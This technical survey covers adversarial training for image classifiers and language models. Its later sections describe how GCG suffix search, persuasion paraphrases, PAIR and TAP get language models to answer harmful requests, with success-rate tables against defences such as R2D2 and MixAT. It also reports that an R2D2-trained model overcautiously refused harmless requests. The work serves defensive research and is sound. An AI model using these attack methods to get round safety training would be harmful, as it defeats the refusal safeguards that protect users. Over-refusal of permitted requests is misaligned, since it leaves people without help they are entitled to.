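Restarts matter because a single attack can end at a weak local maximum. Suppose a random start has a 10% chance of leading to a perturbation that fools the network on a particular image. One attack misses it 90% of the time, ten restarts 35%, and twenty 12%. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust.

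Step 3 shows whether the attack has converged. *MemLoss* (2025), which recycles adversarial examples during training, reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 52.23% with 40 PGD steps to 52.13% with 200.

An attack can converge and still be weak. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. When an outside tester also used 1,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images. AutoAttack later gave 54.92% on the full test set, with about a twentieth of the computation per image that the restart attack used. The last two results are compatible, given the sampling error with 1,000 images.

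### What AutoAttack does

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings:

| Part | How it searches | Most work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a different loss | 900 steps |
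| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that produces each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square | Tries random changes without using gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set points during the attack, it checks whether to shorten the step. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the strongest perturbation found so far. Returning to that perturbation is a warm start within a single attack, and because the model's weights are fixed, the perturbation stays as strong as when it was found.

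The second APGD run replaces cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes when a network is very confident, even if a small perturbation would change its answer. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this. Write z_y for the network's output for the correct class, and z₁, z₂, z₃ for its three largest outputs in order:

```
DLR = − ( z_y − largest output for a wrong class ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )
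```

If the correct class has an output of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every output by 100 leaves the network's decisions and DLR unchanged, but the probability of the correct class rises from 0.98 to a value the computer rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. The targeted version of DLR uses a similar ratio for each wrong class.

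The attack's loss function mattered more than its step size in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

Some networks almost completely resist one attack in AutoAttack but fail under another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.2% under targeted APGD. Another lost no accuracy under FAB, but Square lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

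Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. The differences for three familiar training methods on CIFAR-10 were smaller:

| Training | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Free | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| FGSM from random noise | 46.06% | 43.21% |

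Free training and FGSM from random noise looked equally robust in the original tests. Under AutoAttack, free training was 1.7 points behind.

AutoAttack can take more computation than fast training. If a forward pass and a backward pass to the image take the same computation, its four attacks need the equivalent of up to 9,700 forward passes per image. Skipping images on which an earlier attack has already succeeded roughly halves this for a network with 50% robust accuracy. Testing 10,000 images then takes about twice as much computation as 100 epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The two APGD attacks account for less than a quarter of the testing computation. Pan used only these two during development because adding the others changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points, but the final test should still include all four.

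Even the full set of attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness, and Croce and Hein present the set as a minimum test. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starting points are not the best choice for an attack and that most existing attacks still overestimate robustness.

### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences and found that seven relied on gradients that misled attacks. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Their warning signs suggest four checks:

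- Compare FGSM with PGD. FGSM should not succeed more often.
- Compare attacks that use the network's gradients with attacks that don't, such as Square or examples made on another network. The attacks without gradients should succeed less often.
- Raise ε well above its usual value. Accuracy should keep falling, and reach zero when the attack can change the image without limit.
- Take images that PGD failed to break and try at least 100,000 random perturbations on each. None should fool the network. This is slow, so a few dozen images are enough.

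Mądry and colleagues' PGD training passed these checks, but passing does not prove that a network is robust. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their signs might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. The first check also misses an ordinary case of catastrophic overfitting, in which PGD succeeds far more often than FGSM.

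A failed check does not show how serious the masking is either. On MNIST, Square was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested. These included the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 88.6% accuracy under Square and 90.6% under APGD. Gradient attacks miss some perturbations on that network, but it is still robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore proposes measuring the degree of masking.

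The gap between accuracy under PGD-50 and under AutoAttack is a rough measure of gradient masking that needs no extra tests. It was about four points in Pan's healthy CIFAR-10 runs. In the run whose collapse PGD-10 had failed to detect on held-out images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.6%, 18 points lower than under PGD-50. A gap that wide is a reason to check further, although it does not prove masking.

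### The FastAT Benchmark

A strong test is not enough for a fair comparison if the networks were trained differently, as they probably were in the original tests of ATTA. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, tried to remove such differences by re-implementing more than twenty methods in one program.

They trained every network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and image augmentation. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. They kept the weights with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 include:

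| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack (± standard deviation) | Seconds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.6% | 49.44 ± 0.14% | 2,552 | 1.40 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 GB |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 GB |
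| FGSM from random noise | 77.7% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 GB |

FGSM-PGI starts from stored perturbations, while FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation that all the images share. The ranking was similar on the harder datasets:

| Training | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 GB |
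| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 25.84% | 18.90% | 10,994 | 4.58 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 GB |
| Free | 21.76% | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 GB |
| PGD | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 | 4.47 GB |
| FGSM from random noise | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 | 4.56 GB |

### Which PGD result to compare with

Pan and Yao say they averaged the weights for every method, but they list PGD training in two rows, one with averaging and one without. If the statement were literally true, both rows would describe the same method.

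The memory figures suggest that, unlike the other methods, plain PGD didn't use weight averaging. It used 0.09 GB less than PGD with averaged weights on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, even though Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many pixels. Because the gap didn't grow with the images, it probably comes from an extra copy of the weights. FGSM from random noise and N-FGSM used as much memory as PGD with averaged weights, so they probably keep this copy too. Pan also describes the benchmark's plain FGSM network as rescued by weight averaging.

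The fair comparison is therefore with averaged PGD. FGSM-PGI was 5.6 points more robust than plain PGD on CIFAR-10 but 0.6 points less robust than averaged PGD. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, the only single-step method in the benchmark that matched or surpassed averaged PGD on any dataset was LIET, which removes label information during training. It led by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between seeds.

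The same mismatch affects free training. It matched plain PGD on CIFAR-10 in less than a third of the time, but averaged weights probably helped.

### What the stored starts gained

FGSM-PGI came within about 0.6 points of averaged PGD on both CIFAR datasets and 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and took 38% to 39% as long. It was 2.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The comparison also depended on the test, since FGSM-PGI appeared to beat averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points under PGD-50.

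FGSM-UAP used almost no extra memory and was 0.45 points behind FGSM-PGI on each CIFAR dataset and 0.65 points behind on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI's lead is larger than variation between seeds would normally produce, so it is probably real under these settings. But it is small, and LIET was slightly more robust than FGSM-PGI on all three datasets while using about as little memory as FGSM-UAP.

FGSM-RS-CS and FGSM-MEP-CS allow a more direct comparison of starting points because both add the same technique for making training converge smoothly. FGSM-RS-CS starts from random noise, and FGSM-MEP-CS starts from the stored momentum that Jia and colleagues use.

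| Dataset | Random noise (FGSM-RS-CS) | Stored momentum (FGSM-MEP-CS) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.64% | 45.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.20% | 24.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 18.74% | 18.23% |

Random noise did better than stored starts under AutoAttack on every dataset and took less time and memory. This shows that stored starts don't improve every single-step method, but not that they are harmful, since the two methods may need different settings.

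The benchmark cannot show how much of FGSM-PGI's result comes from its stored perturbations, because it has no run that keeps the same penalty but uses random starts instead. It also has no two-step PGD run with averaged weights. If the PGD runs used seven to ten steps, two-step PGD would take roughly 2,500 to 2,750 seconds on CIFAR-10, about as long as FGSM-PGI, without storing any perturbations.

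Repeated runs matter most for methods that sometimes collapse. Two runs at 46.2% and one at 36.9% would produce the average and spread listed for FGSM from random noise, so a paper that reported a single run could make the method look much better or worse. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, varied even more on CIFAR-10. It averaged 50.7% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would explain the AutoAttack figures. In that case, the PGD-10 test used to choose the weights did not detect that one run had almost no robustness to AutoAttack.

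### The memory used by stored starts

On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI used 1.15 GB more memory than FGSM from random noise. This is consistent with storing the momentum variant's two arrays, which take 1.23 GB, or 1.14 GB if a gigabyte means 1,024³ bytes.

The same calculation underestimates the extra memory needed on Tiny-ImageNet. Each array for its 100,000 training images takes 4.6 GB, but FGSM-PGI used 14 GB more than FGSM from random noise, which is closer to three arrays than two. A temporary copy might explain the difference, since it would count towards peak memory even if the program deleted it soon afterwards. Allocating the arrays carefully and storing one byte per value could reduce the extra memory to about 2.3 GB.

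### How far the benchmark's results apply

The images are small, the networks are all about the size of ResNet-18, and every run uses ε = 8/255 and 100 epochs. Larger networks and larger ε have changed the results of single-step methods elsewhere, and a shorter run would leave less time for a collapse. The benchmark also omits ATTA and ATAS, so it doesn't test methods that build up a perturbation in small steps over several epochs.

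Using the same settings for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a learning rate or weight decay that suits one method can make another perform worse. Pan and Yao chose the settings for methods that other researchers had designed, and Pan also co-wrote FGSM-UAP, LIET and one of the benchmark's attacks. This doesn't invalidate the results, and the code is public, but an independent group should repeat the closest comparisons. The half-point gap between FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP could easily disappear if someone tuned each method separately with the same number of trial runs.

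## Continuing attacks on prompts while training language models

The case for reusing attacks is much stronger for language models than for image models. A stored attack on a language model is a short piece of text, but improving it by one step can take over a hundred times as much compute as training on it. With images, a stored perturbation usually takes up more space than the image, and an attack step takes no more compute than a weight update.

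### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Attackers try to make it answer requests that it should refuse, often by adding a suffix of odd-looking tokens to the request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these attacks with attacks on images, which make small changes that preserve the meaning. A prompt attack may use any text that produces a harmful answer, so the threat model is a set of token sequences with no ε to limit their distance from the original.

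PGD can't search this set directly, because there is no token halfway between two others. The standard alternative is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. With typical settings for a ten-token suffix, one step works as follows:

```
1  run the model forward and backward once to get a gradient for each suffix token
2  at each position, list the 256 replacement tokens that look best by the gradient
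3  choose 128 of these 2,560 swaps at random and run the model forward on each
4  make the swap with the best loss
```

Line 3 is necessary because the gradient only approximates the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. A swap that looks promising based on the gradient may do nothing, so the attack has to test it.

Those trials take up nearly all the compute. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for five GCG steps, or 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step. The table compares this with PGD on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The comparison uses the earlier estimate that a forward pass and a backward pass to the input each take a third as much compute as a training pass.

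| Attack step | Forward passes | Backward passes | Compute relative to one training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on embeddings | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| GCG with 128 candidates | 129 | 1 | 43 |
| GCG with 512 candidates | 513 | 1 | 171 |

With 512 candidates, five GCG steps take about 860 times as much compute as training on the resulting prompt. A program can reduce this by processing the text before the suffix only once, since all the candidates share it. It can also test many candidates in parallel, but the steps still have to run one after another.

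Prompts take far less storage than image perturbations. At four bytes per token, a 100-token prompt takes 400 bytes, compared with about 12 KB for a CIFAR-10 perturbation and 600 KB for an ImageNet one.

GCG also depends heavily on its starting point because each step changes only one token. Five steps from a cold start can replace at most half of a ten-token suffix. A warm start keeps the tokens found in earlier steps, so the new steps can improve on them.

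### Continuing old prompts in R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues used this idea in Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method for training a language model to refuse harmful requests. They drew on the work on fast adversarial training for images, citing free training in particular. R2D2 is closer to ATTA, however, because each stored prompt keeps its own target and continues from its own last version. With their settings, the procedure is:

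```
1  fill a pool with 180 prompts, each paired with a harmful target answer
2  for each of 500 training steps:
3      draw 8 prompts from the pool
4      improve each with 5 GCG steps on the current weights and store the result
5      update the weights using the 8 improved prompts and ordinary conversations
6      every 50 steps, reset a random 20% of the pool
```

Line 6 makes the prompts more varied. The search can get stuck on a suffix that no single token swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would, and a reset lets it start again from a different suffix.

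Write p(t | x) for the probability that the model gives the target answer t after prompt x. The attack and the training then use these losses:

```
GCG attack:      − log p(t | x)

away loss:       − log( 1 − p(t | x) )
toward loss:     − log p(refusal | x)
training loss:   away + toward + ordinary fine-tuning loss
```

GCG lowers its loss by making the harmful answer more likely. The away loss makes that answer less likely, and the toward loss teaches the model to give a fixed refusal instead. The third term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. Without it, the model could lower the other two terms by refusing everything.

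The away loss has the most effect when the attack is strong. A small change in log p changes the away loss by p/(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 9 when p is 0.9 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. If p is the probability of a whole answer, it can easily be small, since ten tokens with a probability of 50% each give a p of about 0.001. A stale prompt therefore contributes little through the away loss, although the toward loss still trains the model to refuse it.

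Stored prompts have less time to go stale than stored image perturbations. With 8 of 180 prompts drawn at each step, a prompt returns after 22.5 weight updates on average, while a CIFAR-10 image returns after 391. But a single update may change a language model's behaviour more or less than it would an image classifier's.

### How much computation R2D2 saves

Over 500 training steps, R2D2 attacks 4,000 prompts, counting repeats, with five GCG steps each, for a total of 20,000 GCG steps. A full GCG attack usually takes 500 steps, so running 4,000 attacks from scratch would take 2 million steps, a hundred times as many. Xhonneux and colleagues state that one attack needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, which is consistent with 500 steps of 514 passes each, or 257,000 passes.

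Running times lead to a similar conclusion without assuming a number of steps. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one A100 graphics card to attack one prompt from scratch on a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, 4,000 fresh attacks would take 1,333 card-hours. The whole R2D2 run, including the weight updates, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 card-hours.

The total saving is probably closer to a factor of ten than a hundred. If 500 GCG steps take 20 minutes, 20,000 take about 13 card-hours, a tenth of the run. The other 115 card-hours presumably went on fine-tuning and overhead, or the GCG steps ran more slowly during training. With fresh attacks, the run would have needed those 115 card-hours plus 1,333 for the attacks, or about 1,450 in total, eleven times what it actually used.

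A stored prompt also receives far fewer than 500 steps of improvement. Each prompt gets about 11 GCG steps per 50 training steps, and then R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool. Averaged over the run, a prompt has had about 35 GCG steps since its last reset when the model trains on it, including the five it has just received. Fresh 35-step attacks would take seven times as many steps as R2D2, compared with a hundred times as many for fresh 500-step attacks. Some of the stored prompt's 35 steps were taken against older weights, so it may be weaker than a fresh prompt given the same number of steps.

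Measuring how much strength this loses would require training one model with stored prompts and another with fresh attacks of 35 or 500 steps. Mazeika and colleagues' comparison with other models shows that R2D2 works, but doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the prompts.

### R2D2's resistance to GCG

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an openly available model, and tested it on HarmBench, their collection of 510 harmful behaviours. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the Meta models that had been the most resistant to GCG until then. These results are from early 2024, and all three models are now old.

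The test began each attack from scratch, so it measured resistance to more than the prompts in the pool. Running GCG for longer also failed to break the model, because the attack could not reach a low loss. But the model was less resistant to attacks that work differently from GCG.

R2D2 also made the model somewhat less useful. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. More seriously, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", apparently because they had the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in training. Benchmarks like MT-Bench can miss this problem.

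### Replaying finished attacks

A program can also store finished attacks and train on them again without improving them. This resembles training on a fixed set of adversarial images, except that the program keeps adding new attacks. Such replay is not a warm start, because the program uses the old prompts as training examples rather than as starting points for new attacks.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained text classifiers in this way. In each round, they used GCG to attack the current model on 200 texts and added the results to a growing pool of attacks. They then drew 1,000 training examples from the pool and clean data. Their models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights, and the tasks included detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive.

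On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The models also resisted a stronger version of the training attack, and their accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to become equally robust.

Replay still leaves an attacker with an advantage. When the defender doubled the adversarial training compute for a model of fixed size, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. Howe and colleagues suggest this might change if training attacks used less compute.

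He, Lin and colleagues re-ran this method as a baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026). They label it "R2D2", but it draws on a pool of finished attacks, as Howe and colleagues did, rather than continuing earlier attacks, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

Their version samples the pool by rank, favouring recent attacks and those on which the model has a high loss. If the sampling weight falls as exp(−0.005 × rank), the last attack in a pool of 1,000 has 0.7% of the weight of the first. This limits the damage from stale attacks, since the program rarely selects them. Sampling by rank doesn't repair those attacks, though further GCG steps might.

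Replay uses about as few GCG steps per training example as R2D2. For Pythia-1.4B, the smallest of their three models, He and colleagues ran four rounds of 200 attacks, with an average of 15.5 GCG steps per attack. Each round trained on 1,600 examples, counting repeats, and 80% of these were attacked texts. They therefore used each attack about 6.4 times, which works out to 2.4 GCG steps per use. For Llama-3.1-8B, replay took about 5.3 steps per use. R2D2 takes five steps per use but improves the prompt every time, so it would be worthwhile to compare the two directly at equal compute.

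Weight updates took less than 3% of the compute in each of He and colleagues' replay runs. Their figures imply about 0.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% for Pythia-1.4B. Halving the number of GCG steps would therefore nearly halve the total. Howe and colleagues start each suffix from arbitrary tokens, and starting new attacks from suffixes already in the pool might reduce the number of steps needed.

### Attacking a smaller copy of the model

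The method that He and colleagues propose reduces the computation in each attack step instead of reusing old attacks. It builds on latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. These numbers are continuous, so PGD can attack them without trying token swaps. Their version takes eight attack steps from a new starting point for each batch.

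They run the attack on a pruned copy of the model, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. The copy lacks 25% of the neurons in the blocks that hold about two-thirds of the weights. To choose which neurons to keep, they multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Neurons with large products are both active and able to change the loss, so keeping them should make the perturbation point in nearly the same direction as one computed on the full model.

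The defence is also small, with between 0.0066% and 0.0203% as many trainable weights as the full model. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank correction, which can change the hidden states only in a limited number of directions. The correction covers a window of tokens at the end of the text. When it covered only the last token, the attack could still influence the result through earlier tokens.

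They tested the classifiers on film reviews (IMDB), spam (EnronSpam) and a task that asks whether two passwords match. GCG succeeded at the following rates:

| Training | IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | IMDB, Qwen-2.5-3B | IMDB, Pythia-1.4B | EnronSpam, Pythia-1.4B | Passwords, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Pool of GCG attacks | 58% | 35% | 19% | 11% | 4% |
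| Attacks on embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% | not reported | not reported |
| Attacks on hidden states | 2% | 10% | 14% | 29% | 88% |
| Pruned copy and low-rank correction | 15% | 26% | 33% | 8% | 52% |

The new method used 29.6% less compute per step on average than ordinary latent adversarial training. Measured times fell by 12.7% on Qwen and 31.8% on Pythia, and peak memory fell by more than half on both. However, all three models trained with the new method were less robust on IMDB.

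Pruning works only in moderation. On IMDB with Pythia, removing 25% of the neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing 50% raised it to 89%. The choice of neurons matters just as much, since removing a random 25% raised the success rate to 95%.

Training with the pool used far more compute than latent training, 22 times as much on Llama and five to six times as much on the smaller models. It was still by far the best defence on the password task, where the inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens. A ten-token suffix is a huge change to such short inputs, and training on hidden states did little to make the model robust to it. Attacks on real text may therefore be worth the extra compute when continuous perturbations are a poor substitute.

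These results need some caution. The test attack took only ten GCG steps, fewer than any attack in the pool. It covered 100 texts, so the standard error is up to five points. He and colleagues also describe drawing the pool's training texts and the test texts from the same set of 100. The pool-trained Llama and Pythia models scored 100% on clean IMDB texts, compared with 97.1% and 94.4% on validation data before adversarial training, which is consistent with training on the test texts. Such an overlap would inflate the pool's results, including on the password task.

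### Attacking afresh in embedding space

Xhonneux and colleagues also replace text attacks with continuous ones, but perturb the embeddings at the model's input. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε to each token's embedding. Each attack takes ten PGD steps that make a harmful answer more likely.

The program then trains the model to refuse the perturbed prompt, as R2D2 does, and also trains it on ordinary conversations. It lowers log p for the harmful answer directly, because R2D2's away loss gave a considerably worse balance in the experiments. Since log p can fall without limit, a cut-off stops training from pushing it too far. A second version, CAPO, replaces these terms with a preference loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so it does not need the ordinary conversations.

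The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any real text, so it was not obvious that this training would help against attacks in prompts. In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights, it considerably improved average robustness to text attacks. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true attack success rate could still be about 7%. Fine-tuning another model, Gemma, with the same loss but no attacks did not improve robustness, which suggests that the attacks were essential. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why robustness in embedding space carries over to prompts.

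Ten embedding steps need 20 passes, while R2D2's five GCG steps need 2,570, or 128.5 times as many. The ratio was similar in timings on an A100, where a weight update took 3.2 seconds for 64 prompts with CAT and 1,568 seconds for 256 prompts with R2D2, about 120 times as long per prompt.

Xhonneux and colleagues also say that their training takes 299 times less compute overall. They compare CAPO with R2D2 and assume that R2D2 ran for 2,000 steps with batches of 256, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight attacked prompts each. With those settings, R2D2's attacks need about 10.3 million passes. The batch sizes and numbers of steps listed for the new methods imply about 1 million for CAT and 0.46 million for CAPO, which is about 10 and 22 times fewer. Even so, CAT trained on about 50,000 attacked prompts with a tenth of the attack compute that R2D2 used for 4,000.

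These attacks take so little compute that a warm start can save little more. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, a CAT update with k attack steps takes 4k + 8 units of compute, where a forward pass takes two. Going from ten steps to one would reduce this from 48 units to 12, so a warm start could cut compute by a factor of four at most. But Xhonneux and colleagues obtained similar robustness with a single step of size ε from a cold start, though with a slightly larger loss of usefulness. A practitioner can therefore get most of the possible saving without storing anything.

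The perturbations would also take much more space to store than text. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, such as Mistral 7B, the perturbation for a 100-token prompt takes 1.6 MB, about 4,000 times as much as the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues did not need R2D2's methods of saving compute, and computed a new attack at every training step.

Stored prompts are more useful when training has to include some real text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds text attacks to continuous training and takes about as long as CAT. The same paper cites evidence that training on short suffixes also protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. A program could then store and continue short suffixes, which GCG can replace completely in fewer steps.

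## Widening the attacks a language model is trained on

A pool of GCG prompts teaches a model to resist GCG, but a real attacker can choose a different method. Mazeika and colleagues ran a range of attacks on the R2D2 model and on Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model but had no adversarial training. The attacks succeeded at these rates on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours:

| Attack | How it forms a prompt | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Reduction |
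|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds an optimised suffix to the request | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request into texts that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | Gradually alters a readable prompt | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| PAP | Rewords the request persuasively | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| PAIR | Has another language model revise the request | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | Does the same, following several revisions at once | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

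R2D2 nearly eliminated GCG's successes but hardly affected TAP's. TAP's drop of 5.7 points is less than twice its standard error. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model may need to be trained on several different kinds of attack before it becomes robust to unfamiliar ones.

The form of the prompt doesn't explain every result. Human jailbreaks look nothing like GCG suffixes, but their success rate fell by 79%, possibly because they are fixed texts, whereas PAIR and TAP revise a prompt after seeing the model's answer. AutoDAN also revises its prompts, but like GCG it tries to make one particular answer more likely, and R2D2 trains the model to make such answers unlikely. The training may therefore have been narrow in the attack's goal as well as in the form of its prompts.

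In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) later tested the R2D2 model and also found it weak against prompts structured differently from those in its training.

### Why refreshing the pool does not help

Each prompt R2D2 stores is the original request followed by an optimised suffix. GCG steps and resets change only the suffix, so they can't produce a paraphrase of the request. A long enough suffix could in principle contain a persuasive argument, but GCG is very unlikely to find one by swapping single tokens.

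This problem is easier to handle in image models. After catastrophic overfitting, a longer PGD attack can still find the perturbations that the training attack misses. With a language model's prompts, the developer has to add a different kind of attack.

### Three problems with similar symptoms

A model can do well in training and badly in use because its stored attacks have gone stale, because they are all of one kind, or because they all ask for similar things. The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which problem a model has. Four measurements of attack success are enough:

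```
A = stored prompts, without further improvement
B = new attacks of the training kind, on the training requests
C = new attacks of the training kind, on held-out requests
D = attacks of other kinds, on the training requests
```

| Result | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A is low, B is high | Stale attacks | Take more steps per visit, or reset the pool more often |
| B is low, C is high | Narrow set of requests | Add other kinds of request |
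| B is low, D is high | Narrow attack | Add other kinds of attack |

A low value of A means little by itself, since it is also what successful training produces.

R2D2's results fit the last two rows. On HarmBench's standard behaviours, which are short requests that need no other material, new GCG attacks never succeeded but TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time, a difference that staleness can't explain. The contextual behaviours, which come with a passage of background text, show the other weakness. With no attack, the R2D2 model complied with 1% of standard requests and 48% of contextual ones. Zephyr complied with 83% and 86%, so the contextual requests were not much harder to refuse to begin with. R2D2's gap is probably due to the pool containing mostly standard requests.

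The test attacks in D have to stay out of training. Once a developer adds PAIR to the training data, testing with PAIR no longer measures resistance to unfamiliar attacks, so the developer needs another attack to measure it.

Small tests can make these distinctions hard to detect. The standard error of a success rate is up to 8 percentage points with 40 requests and up to 3.5 with 200. Large tests with GCG are slow. At 20 minutes per attack, testing 100 requests takes about 33 hours on one A100.

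### Mixing text attacks with continuous ones

MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, applies continuous adversarial training (CAT) to paraphrased requests as well as plain ones. For half of the batches, the program rewords each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then perturbs the embeddings of the result, as CAT does. With x for a request and R(x) for the set of its paraphrases, training covers:

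```
CAT:      x + δ                      with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
MixAT:    x′ + δ,  x′ in R(x)        with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Paraphrasing a request moves the attack's starting point much further than a small perturbation could, and the continuous attack then searches near the paraphrase. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests.

They tested each version of Zephyr 7B with seven attacks on 40 HarmBench requests. In the table, "any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of the seven succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

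| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
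| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

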